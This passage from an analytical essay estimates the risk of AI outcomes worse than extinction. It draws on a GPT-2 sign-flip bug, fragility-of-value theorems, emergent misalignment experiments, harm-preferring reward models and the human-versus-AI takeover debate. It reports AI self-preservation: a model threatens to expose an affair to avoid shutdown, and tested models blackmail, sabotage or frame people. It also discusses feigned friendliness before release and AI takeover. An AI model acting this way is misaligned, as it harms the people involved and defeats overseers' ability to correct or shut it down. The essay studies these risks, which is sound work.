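The bug led to an argument on LessWrong, in a thread called *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. The person who started the thread had thought that the worst AI outcomes would require something like a "negative miracle". They wondered whether the GPT-2 case showed otherwise and, if so, whether current alignment work might be doing more harm than good.

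One commenter answered that a sign flip is that dangerous only if nearly everything else about the AI is right. An AI that minimised a poor description of human values would use people as fuel and building material, which would cause extinction rather than create a hell. The original poster objected that GPT-2 had also worked well apart from the sign. The commenter replied that GPT-2 was a weak system, and that a more capable successor that wrote computer programs would probably just write garbage code if someone reversed its reward.

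Another reply was that an AI learning from a reversed reward would start to behave badly while it was still weak, so its developers would see the problem and turn it off. One participant said this argument had lowered their probability of a catastrophe by about a factor of ten, from a very rough 1 in 3,000. The person who made the argument put the chance at under one in a million. They thought such an AI would most likely fail to learn anything, and said this had happened many times in their own work. They didn't go lower mainly because they distrusted extremely small probabilities. Someone else also defended a figure of about one in a million, but because the error had already happened once at a major AI company and greater care in future might make it only ten times less likely.

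These estimates are hard to compare. The figure of under one in a million was an estimate of the chance that, once the sign had flipped, the AI would kill everyone before anybody noticed. It didn't cover how often signs flip or how likely the result is to be worse than extinction, and nobody in the thread had data on either question.

The argument about timing also had an exception, which its author acknowledged. A sign error could be dangerous if an AI already knows a great deal about the world when it receives its goal as code that it follows literally. The author doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Current practice is somewhere in between. Developers first train a language model on text, which gives it most of its knowledge before they start shaping its behaviour with rewards. But the rewards change the model gradually, and people can look at what it does along the way.

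Looking for a problem helps only if the AI's behaviour reveals it. Someone in the thread asked whether an AI with a flipped sign could pretend to be friendly until its release. The reply was that the AI would need time to learn to deceive, and its developers would notice the flip before then. This is less reassuring for a model that is already very capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that people may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because more of its thinking happens internally. Lindsey's first example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

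Even so, a complete sign flip is one of the easier errors to catch, because it changes how the AI judges almost everything. Another commenter doubted that anyone would train a single network from start to finish and hand the economy over to it. If there were many interlocking systems with any checks between them, one with a reversed reward would be unlikely to end up in control. An error that changes almost nothing until the AI is powerful might be more dangerous.

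### What the fragility theorems prove

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study errors of this kind mathematically. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. They call the test a proxy condition and any set of values that passes it a proxy.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number N of possible states. People give each state a value from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. The agent passes the test if its values differ from theirs in no more than a fraction β of the states. As its power grows, the agent makes the states it values most increasingly likely. Its values, which serve as a proxy for human values, are catastrophic if expected human value falls to that of the worst available state in the limit of unlimited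 power.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/N, meaning that the test allows at least one wrong state. In their proof, the agent values the state that people value least at 1 and values every other state as people do. No other state has a value of 1, so a powerful agent will head for the worst one.

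In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. A needless turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

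The agent is right about three of the four states but will still cause a crash. Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so a junction with 20 switches has more than a million. A test that tolerated one error per million states would still pass a catastrophic proxy.

If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy requires more errors, because the agent must undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one. With m perfect states, and at least three different values in all, it requires m + 1 errors. People are therefore safer if they would be completely happy with many different worlds rather than only one.

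Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. In that case, the test ignores small disagreements and requires large ones to be rare. However strict the test is, it cannot exclude every catastrophic proxy, because a proxy can match human values everywhere except for a very thin spike at the worst point.

In a third version, the agent cares about everything that people care about but makes different trade-offs. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. It will at least end up where it can't improve one thing it values without making another worse. How bad this is for people depends on which combinations are possible. The agent can reach the worst combination only if the set of possible combinations has an unusual shape.

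These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that the spike in their proof isn't a particularly natural error. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Turning the theorems into probabilities would require an estimate of how likely training is to produce each proxy. One obvious approach is to assume that training favors simple functions, but the probabilities then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

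The theorems also don't show that a close proxy is worse than a distant one. Making the test stricter can only remove proxies. Suppose the railway agent gets one state wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. It will prefer the crash only if the error falls on the crash and the new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 percent. An agent that assigns all four values at random will prefer the crash 25 percent of the time. On these assumptions, the near miss is a tenth as likely to prefer the crash. Other assumptions could reverse the order, for instance if errors tended to concentrate on the worst states.

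SignFlip isn't a near miss by this measure. It reverses the human values at the junction, giving the four states 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, so it is wrong about every state and fails any reasonable test. SignFlip is close to success because one small change to the code would fix it, while the railway agent is close because it agrees with people nearly everywhere. Testing is good at finding errors like SignFlip's but bad at finding errors like the railway agent's.

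Finally, "catastrophic" in these theorems means the worst state available. If the worst thing an agent can do is kill everyone, a catastrophic proxy leads to extinction, as a paperclip maximiser would. The theorems apply equally to extinction and to outcomes worse than extinction, so they can't show that near misses make the worse outcomes more likely.

The share of near misses among futures that people survive depends heavily on how hard full alignment is. In another online discussion, one person argued that if people survive, the AI is probably aligned, because most misaligned AIs would kill everyone, aligned ones wouldn't, and alignment wasn't so unlikely. For example, if the chance of alignment is 30 percent and 5 percent of misaligned AIs leave survivors, only about 10 percent of futures with survivors have a misaligned AI. The other person thought full alignment extremely unlikely.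 If its chance is 1 percent and the 5 percent figure stays the same, the share is about 83 percent. Both results are upper limits on the share of near misses, because most futures with survivors and a misaligned AI need not be worse than extinction.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models can show what sorts of errors training produces. The most surprising result is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) when they fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw.

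The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. But it also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. Another language model judged the answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance; *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports it as 6 percent.

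The researchers tried several variations to find the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The code was identical in that case, so the misalignment seems to have come from the apparent intention behind the code.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that the rate rises to about 50 percent in the more capable GPT-4.1 and is close to zero in weaker models. They also got the effect from number sequences. They asked a model to be evil while it continued the sequences, which produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and then trained on the sequences alone. Other groups produced rates of up to 40 percent by training on bad medical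 advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from 0 to 40.7 percent.

The damage is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour can differ considerably in which of eight kinds they show. The overall rate alone therefore reveals little about what a model would do with real power.

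One explanation is that the model already represents what a malicious character is like, and narrow training activates that representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence for this. Blocking a particular part of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding the same activity to an untouched model produced it. If this explanation is right, a language model that goes wrong may fall into a pattern it learned from human writing, such as that of a villain. That would make it unlike a paperclip maximiser, which is interested in people only as material.

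These experiments aren't near misses in the strict sense, because the researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, but they show that a small error in training can have large and unexpected effects. Their relevance to real alignment work depends on how often developers let such data in by accident and whether they would notice. At these rates they probably would notice, and they would soon withdraw a chatbot that recommended murder in one conversation out of five.

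### Reward models that prefer harm

Reward models are a more direct place to look for something like a sign flip, since they supply the objective that other models learn to pursue. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance. They labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. They then tested the models on pairs from seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety.

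One of the models at first never preferred a harmful answer. After the training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in about 86 percent of pairs from other fields, and after the financial training, in about 97 percent. Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about 5 points, from 83.8, so it still worked well in most respects. When Puri and Prakash instead trained it to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, it chose the harmful answer in fewer than 10 percent of pairs. Ordinary language models trained on the same harmful pairs changed much less.

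This resembles SignFlip in that the preference reversed while the competence remained, but the reversal was far from exact. Before the training, harmful answers scored on average 37 points below sound ones. An exact reversal would have put them 37 points above, but they ended up only about 3 points above because the training moved all the scores closer together. The politeness training also moved the scores closer together, and left harmful answers about 3 points below sound ones.

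The reversal also didn't extend to everything. On open-ended questions like those of Betley and colleagues, the reward model preferred harmful answers in only 17 percent of pairs after the medical training and 37 percent after the financial training. On the question of what the AI would do as ruler of the world, the figures were 1 and 18 percent. An AI that learned from such a reward model would probably give very bad advice, but it's much less clear that it would want a terrible world.

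### How unevenly alignment training generalises

Developers can't train an AI on every situation it will meet, so alignment work depends on good behaviour carrying over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things 22 percent of the time on average.

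The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on cases that resemble the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. The model had improved on the test without improving much in general, so the test had become less useful for finding problems.

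A different kind of training carried over better. The team wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which is never tempted itself, gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations improved the test result as much as training on a set of temptation examples about 28 times as large, and the model also did better on the broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

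Kutasov and colleagues think a model without enough relevant training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character instead of being general.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in conversations with several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems. Lindsey, however, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly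 and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Uneven generalisation makes partial success more likely than either complete success or complete failure. It doesn't necessarily make near misses likely, because an AI that behaves well only in familiar situations may still kill everyone in an unfamiliar one. A near miss happens only if the part of human values that keeps minds in existence carries over to new situations but the part that makes their lives good doesn't. None of these experiments measured how often training splits human values in that way.

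### Behaving badly and optimising for harm

A system that optimises for what people disvalue would search for the worst option, and if someone blocked that option, it would search for the next worst. The GPT-2 model did this in a small way. It had learned what kind of text its labellers hated, and it produced that text whatever the prompt.

The models with emergent misalignment don't fit this description. Betley and colleagues call their behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". After learning to write insecure code, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions and usually refused openly harmful requests. A clever enough system could hide a consistent goal behind acceptable answers, but a model doing that would be unlikely to openly recommend hiring a hitman.

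The model that resorts to blackmail is closer to pursuing a goal, but the harm is a means to something else. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model instructed to serve American interests reasoned that it couldn't do so after a shutdown, so it threatened to expose an affair to prevent one. An AI like this could be extremely dangerous, but it would have no reason to fill the universe with suffering unless suffering helped it reach its goal.

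The GPT-2 bug is the only one of these cases in which a trained system pursued what people disvalue as its actual objective. It makes a sign error in some future AI believable, but such errors are easy to spot, so one is unlikely to survive into a system powerful enough to matter. Even if one in a million of the futures that replace averted takeovers ended in SignFlip, this would account for less than a ten-thousandth of v, the chance that such a future is worse than extinction, which is 1.25 percent in the running example. If v is that high, nearly all of it must come from milder near misses such as MisconfiguredMinds, for which there is no direct evidence yet, or from AIs that work exactly as their owners intend.

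## Estimating the chance that obedient AI serves harmful people

Suppose developers learn to build powerful AI that reliably obeys its operators. Such an AI won't seize the world for itself, so extinction becomes less likely. But a dictator who owns one no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might rebel or refuse orders. The chance of an outcome worse than extinction then depends on how often people like that end up in control and what they would do with the power.

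### Obeying an operator and sharing human values

"Alignment" covers two goals. Intent alignment means that an AI tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. Value alignment means that it pursues broader values, such as the interests of everyone its actions affect. If a president orders an AI to rig an election, an intent-aligned AI obeys and a value-aligned AI refuses.

Moving from intent alignment towards value alignment replaces some risk of misuse with some risk of a near miss. A value-aligned AI protects the public from its operators, but only if its developers got its values right. If they made a mistake, they can correct it in an AI that obeys them, but an AI committed to its own values might resist.

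### Why misalignment and misuse trade off

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from an apparent dilemma about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. If its goals differ from what its designers intended, it will probably seek power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and it may disempower humanity to get them. If its goals match what its operators want, the operators can use it to dominate everyone else. Misuse on this scale also seems to require alignment, since nobody can run a dictatorship through an AI that doesn't do what they want.

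They conclude that this is a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma, because neither half is true by definition. A misaligned AI is not necessarily very likely to take over. It might act on habits tied to particular situations. Or it might have a goal it can finish, such as having fun tonight, which gives it less use for unlimited power than a goal like maximising pleasure.

An aligned AI is not necessarily easy to misuse. That depends partly on whose goals it follows. An AI that serves one company may ignore everyone else's interests, while one that serves every being that matters morally would take all their interests into account. It also depends on whether the AI's goals change when its operators' goals do. An AI that keeps its operators' original goals would be a poor tool for a long conspiracy, but it may become misaligned with them as their goals change.

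Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. They also describe a case that combines both risks, in which an AI is obedient enough for someone to cause a catastrophe with it, but not aligned enough to make a takeover much less likely. They claim that, other things being equal, more alignment means less risk of takeover and more risk of misuse. How much the risk of misuse rises for a given drop in the risk of takeover is an empirical question. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which could be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse more likely.

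### Which techniques make misuse easier

Most of the techniques that worry Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung train a model with feedback. The feedback comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI's team used on GPT-2, and from another language model in constitutional AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest.

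These tools work for almost any behaviour, good or bad. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers usually train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the first two make a model more useful to everyone, including people who want to cause harm. Harmlessness training is meant to stop the model from helping those people, but users regularly find prompts that get around it, and a little further training can remove it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

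The danger also depends on who has access. Anybody with an account can try a manipulative prompt. Retraining requires more access, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which only the designers have unless somebody publishes or steals them. Designers therefore have the easiest route to misuse, and a government or a criminal group might coerce them. Even corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, which many safety researchers want AI to have, lets whoever is in charge repurpose the AI.

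This is a good argument that alignment techniques make misuse possible, but it doesn't give a rate of misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". Their term "misuse catastrophe" also covers outcomes with very different values. In Nielsen's main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superhuman AI to design and help release a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. If the virus killed everyone, the result would be extinction, with a value of about 0. Misuse of this kind reduces the benefit of alignment but doesn't make outcomes worse than extinction more likely. Those outcomes require someone to gain lasting control and keep the victims alive or create new ones.

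### The case that human takeover is worse

Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group using AI. He makes this comparison in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note that he presents as rough.

He starts from the claim that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than most humans do. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish and cruel, and ordinary life often does too when nobody is watching. Developers can monitor an AI far more closely, and they work hard to reward it for being kind and honest.

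The comparison should be between the kind of human who would seize power and the kind of AI that would, rather than between the average human and the average AI. If somebody has seized the world, that is evidence about their character.

Even if AIs have better values than humans on average, the AIs that would seize power can have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose that we could score values on a scale where higher is better, and that the scores follow bell curves. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. AIs average 1, but we know much less about them, so their spread is 3. If every human or AI scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. The AIs' average is lower because their wider spread makes very bad values more likely.

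Davidson gives two reasons why the effect may be weaker than this for AI. First, whether an agent seizes power depends more on whether it respects law, property and other people's freedom than on how good its ultimate goals are. An AI takeover would therefore show that training for obedience had failed, but would be only moderate evidence that training for good values had failed too. Second, Davidson expects AIs to care about things that people recognise, because humans and AIs seem to use similar concepts.

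Among humans, however, the selection for bad traits could be severe, because the people most willing to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Some might also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson thinks AIs are less likely to be sadistic or vengeful, since developers will try not to reward such traits and an AI with alien values would have no reason to make people suffer as an end in itself. He acknowledges that a ruler with total security and endless wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone, so might behave better once in power.

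Davidson also has doubts about the AI side of the comparison. Future systems may train mostly on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward results rather than kindness. He thinks AIs trained this way could waste large parts of the future, but still expects them to create a lot that humans would value.

### Replies to the comparison

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also appeared on LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One was that an AI's good behaviour in training is weak evidence about its goals, because an AI clever enough to take over would see that behaving well gets it a high reward, whether it cares about people or paperclips. If so, Davidson's evidence about how nice today's models are won't apply to models that could take over. Another commenter pointed out that trained systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, and saw no reason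 to expect humans to understand those goals.

The same commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants everybody dead. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this, since past conquerors needed other people's cooperation. They argued that a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone with machines that were better company.

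If the commenter is right about extinction, human takeover has the better average outcome, but the same claim counts against it in the dominance test. An AI takeover that reliably kills everyone adds no outcomes worse than extinction, whereas a human ruler who keeps people alive might. Human takeovers could therefore account for most of the futures worse than extinction even if most human takeovers are better than extinction.

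Other replies concerned how long a tyranny would last and how far it would spread. One argument was that a bad human regime might be easier to recover from, because human rulers die and sometimes change their minds. The counterargument was that a ruler would ask the AI how to stay in power, and perhaps how to live forever. One person thought that a dictator's cruelty would be mostly local, because power-seekers rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. Another disagreed, arguing that many people have ugly beliefs about how everybody ought to live. That person added that even a ruler who cared only about personal survival would want all the matter within reach, which would leave no room for free societies elsewhere.

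Alignment work should be judged against the takeovers it could prevent, which are those where alignment would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI from a narrow failure is more likely to have kept some human values than an AI from a complete one. Depending on which values it kept, its takeover could be better than extinction, or it could be a near miss that is worse than extinction.

This affects the running example, which assigns a value of 0 to all 10 percentage points of extinction that the intervention averts. If those takeovers would instead have left futures worth 0.2 on average, the intervention's total gain of 0.058 would fall by 0.02 (0.1 × 0.2), or about a third. The intervention might also fail the dominance test at values above extinction, because some of the futures it replaced would have been better than extinction.

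### When a human takeover is worse than extinction

Human takeovers could range from mild to hellish, depending more on the ruler's motives than on the seizure of power itself. Someone who wants wealth, safety and admiration has little reason to make others miserable once AI provides all three. Under such a ruler, people would still lose their freedom and probably most of what the future could have held, so the outcome would be flawed survival. If the ruler replaced everyone with machines that feel nothing, the outcome would be about as bad as extinction.

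A future worse than extinction requires a ruler who wants suffering, or who accepts a great deal of it for some other purpose. Sadism is probably not the most common motive. A commenter in the LessWrong thread listed many others, including revenge, religious dogma, ideas of justice and the wish to preserve a hierarchy. A ruler who believed that heretics deserve endless punishment could cause more suffering than one who enjoyed tormenting a few enemies, because the believer would want to punish every heretic.

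How such a future compares with extinction depends on the scale of the suffering. Suppose a ruler devotes part of the universe's resources to suffering and leaves the rest to happy people, and that the suffering and happiness are equally intense. A classical utilitarian would consider this worse than extinction only if more than half the resources went to suffering, while someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would consider it worse once that share exceeded one eleventh.

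If the ruler hoards everything else and leaves it lifeless, even a small population in misery makes the total value of the outcome negative, though a classical utilitarian would count it as only slightly negative. The total also depends on how long the misery lasts, and so on whether a ruler can lock in a regime's values.

### How common such rulers would have to be

These considerations can go into the running example, where u, the chance that an AI takeover is worse than extinction, is about 0.25 percent. Let h be the chance that the survival which replaces an averted AI takeover falls under the permanent control of one person or a small group. Let w be the chance that such a regime is worse than extinction. This route then contributes

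h × w

to v, the chance that the replacement future is worse than extinction.

If h is 10 percent and w is 2.5 percent, misuse contributes 0.25 percent. So misuse alone would make the worst class more likely if more than one such regime in 40 were worse than extinction. One regime in eight would have to be that bad for misuse to account for all of the 1.25 percent that the running example assumes for v. If only one in 100 were that bad, misuse would contribute 0.1 percent, well below the 0.25 percent that the prevented AI takeovers would have caused.

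None of these figures comes from data. Many dictators have been cruel, but none has had an obedient superhuman AI, and Davidson's argument about selection is a reason not to base the estimate on ordinary people. A w of a few percent seems hard to rule out. Even if w were below the threshold, the dominance test could fail, because a vengeful ruler might deliberately cause far worse suffering than an indifferent AI would cause as a by-product.

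Better techniques for making AI obedient would also be available in the 59.9 percent of futures that the example counts as better than extinction anyway. If they turned one in a thousand of these futures into a tyranny worse than extinction, the chance of the worst class of outcome would rise by another 0.06 percentage points. That is more than half of the 0.1-point increase already in the example. The destination shares don't include this additional increase because they cover only averted extinction.

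### Whom developers want AI to obey

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft ranks the code first, the policies of operators (the businesses and individuals that build products on the models) second, and users' preferences third. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and it must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Gibson (2026) describes in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* red lines that operators and users can't override, including bans on helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

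Microsoft's draft code of conduct mainly targets AI that escapes control. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) describes it as an effort to address concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. If the code worked, it would make AI takeover less likely and also block a good deal of misuse by customers.

The code does much less to prevent misuse by people with authority over the model. A model that never resists correction can't resist someone with the authority to remove its red lines. Microsoft AI, Microsoft's AI division, has said that it wants to "keep humanity in control", but in practice particular people give the commands, so the protection depends on who authorises them and who could replace them. The code changes little for now because Microsoft isn't yet using it to train models. The company plans to use a revised version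 to guide development from 2027, but only for its own models.

Anthropic has moved closer to value alignment. According to *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026), the company announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil good judgement and ethical character, in place of hard-coded rules. A model with a good character could refuse a harmful order that no list of rules had anticipated. But this approach depends more on getting the character right, and Lindsey warns that efforts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow contexts.

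The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use raised the related question of whether an AI supplier may forbid its own government to use the AI in certain ways. Allowing this would put one more obstacle in the way of a government that turned tyrannical, but it would also give company executives a veto that voters can't take away. If suppliers can't set such limits, the remaining limits are the law and the officials who enforce it, which a would-be dictator would try to get rid of first. The answer mainly affects h, the chance that a small group ends up in permanent control, and has little effect on whether an AI takes over by itself.

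Somebody planning a coup won't honour a contract that limits how they use an AI model, but a model trained to refuse such requests still won't help unless they can retrain it.

### Refusal, shared control and governance

The simplest remedy is to train AI to refuse seriously harmful orders, whoever gives them. A model can refuse to help with a coup and still let people shut it down, as Microsoft's draft would require. The plotters would then have to retrain it or find another one, which takes time and may attract attention. An AI that actively resisted misuse would be a stronger barrier, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a sufficiently capable one would usually succeed. But it would also resist people who were trying to correct a mistake in its values.

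A model's refusals offer little protection if anyone can remove them. A commenter in the LessWrong thread saw Davidson's argument as a strong reason to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. People able to rob a large AI company would, as a group, make worse rulers than most. Protecting the weights also makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out of the company.

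Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope some technical research will have similar double benefits. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on strange or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick but doesn't give anybody finer control over its goals. AI control research looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a wider programme of "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent takeover without developing techniques for precisely controlling what an AI does.

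Control can be distributed in two ways, with quite different effects. One is to share authority over a powerful system, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to its basic rules. This makes it harder for one person to seize the system, without giving more people copies of it. The other is to distribute the systems themselves, for example by publishing their weights. That may prevent one group from gaining a monopoly, but it also gives groups such as the doomsday cult access to the systems. Nielsen argues that even if each developer aligns its own systems, proliferation makes the situation unstable, because others can build or retrain systems without the safeguards.

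Spreading the systems could therefore make permanent tyranny less likely but extinction more likely. Starting from the running example before the intervention, suppose spreading them moved 0.05 percentage points of probability from the worst class to extinction, and 1 point from survival to extinction. The surviving futures are worth about 0.6 on average, so the loss is 0.006 and the gain is 0.0005 × k. Spreading the systems is worthwhile only if k is above about 12, so at the example's k of 10 the loss is slightly larger than the gain.

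Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung emphasize governance most, because few governance measures lower the risk of AI takeover while raising the risk of misuse, or the reverse. Developers in a race skimp on safety of every kind, so slowing the race should reduce both risks. They expect the same of independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and checks on who is buying large amounts of computing power. They also argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Laws and institutions can restrain a person who wants to use an AI for harm, but may be unable to restrain an AI that is already strong enough to overpower everyone.

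Governments can also misuse AI, so it matters whose misuse the safeguards cover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to test for misuse by a model's own designers and by people who steal the model, as well as by ordinary users. For instance, an evaluator could measure how much work a few insiders would need to remove a model's refusals, and check whether anyone else would notice.

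## Estimating how good the surviving futures are

The future can go badly even if an AI has the values its makers intended and its owners mean well. Factory farming is a small-scale example. It arose because people wanted cheap meat and gave little thought to the animals, not because its founders were sadists or a machine malfunctioned. DiGiovanni, in a critique of the case for preventing extinction, observes that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to outpace any new human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong.

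The running example assumes that averting extinction leads to a good future 60 percent of the time and to flawed survival, valued at 0.2, 39 percent of the time. Whether these figures are reasonable depends on what people, or the AIs they build, do with the future.

### Neglected minds and locked-in values

Computer programs may one day be treated the way factory-farmed animals are now. If programs can suffer and their owners don't realise it or don't care, the owners could run them in enormous numbers. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who reviewed the case for preventing extinction, give the example of people running violent simulations for fun. DiGiovanni expects people to find it even harder to empathise with such programs than with animals.

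People might also spread ordinary wildlife. Many wild animals starve or die of disease soon after birth, so some researchers suspect that most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, though the evidence is thin. DiGiovanni supposes a one-in-a-million chance that people spread wildlife, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected increase in wild animal suffering is then one Earth's worth, as much as people could remove by ending all of it on Earth. The probability is only a guess, but the example shows how the size of space can make an unlikely mistake matter.

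People can still abolish factory farming, because nothing prevents them from changing their minds. Lock-in happens when a civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe two ways this could happen in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). The first is that somebody gives an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution. Human officials die and change their views, but an AGI can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload an old version to check that its goals haven't drifted. The second is space settlement. If the distances between stars make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, the first group to settle one may keep control of it and preserve the values they brought.

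A short-lived regime could have permanent effects. A dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure twenty more, and still be in charge when AGI arrives. Most such regimes would probably count as flawed survival, but one that ignored the suffering of some group could keep ignoring it, since nobody would be able to object.

Forethought judges, without a formal calculation, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. One reader of the paper doubted that an AGI's values would stay fixed. An AGI that keeps learning may change its plans, and even its concepts, so that a rule about "persons" slowly comes to mean something else. If so, both terrible and good regimes would be less permanent.

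### Existential impact and trajectory impact

An action can change the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and it can change how good the future is if humanity does. Forethought separates the two effects with a formula:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for the baseline of doing nothing useful. The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after is its trajectory impact. The formula gives catastrophe a value of 0.

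Suppose that small terrorist groups can build bioweapons capable of killing everyone, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all times. If the future without a world government is worth 1, then:

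- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an OK outcome, favours the world government anyway, because a 5 percent loss isn't a catastrophe. On average value, the government would be worth forming only if it cost less than 1 percent of the future's value, or if the risk of extinction without it were above 5 percent. (A very risk-averse person might still want it.)

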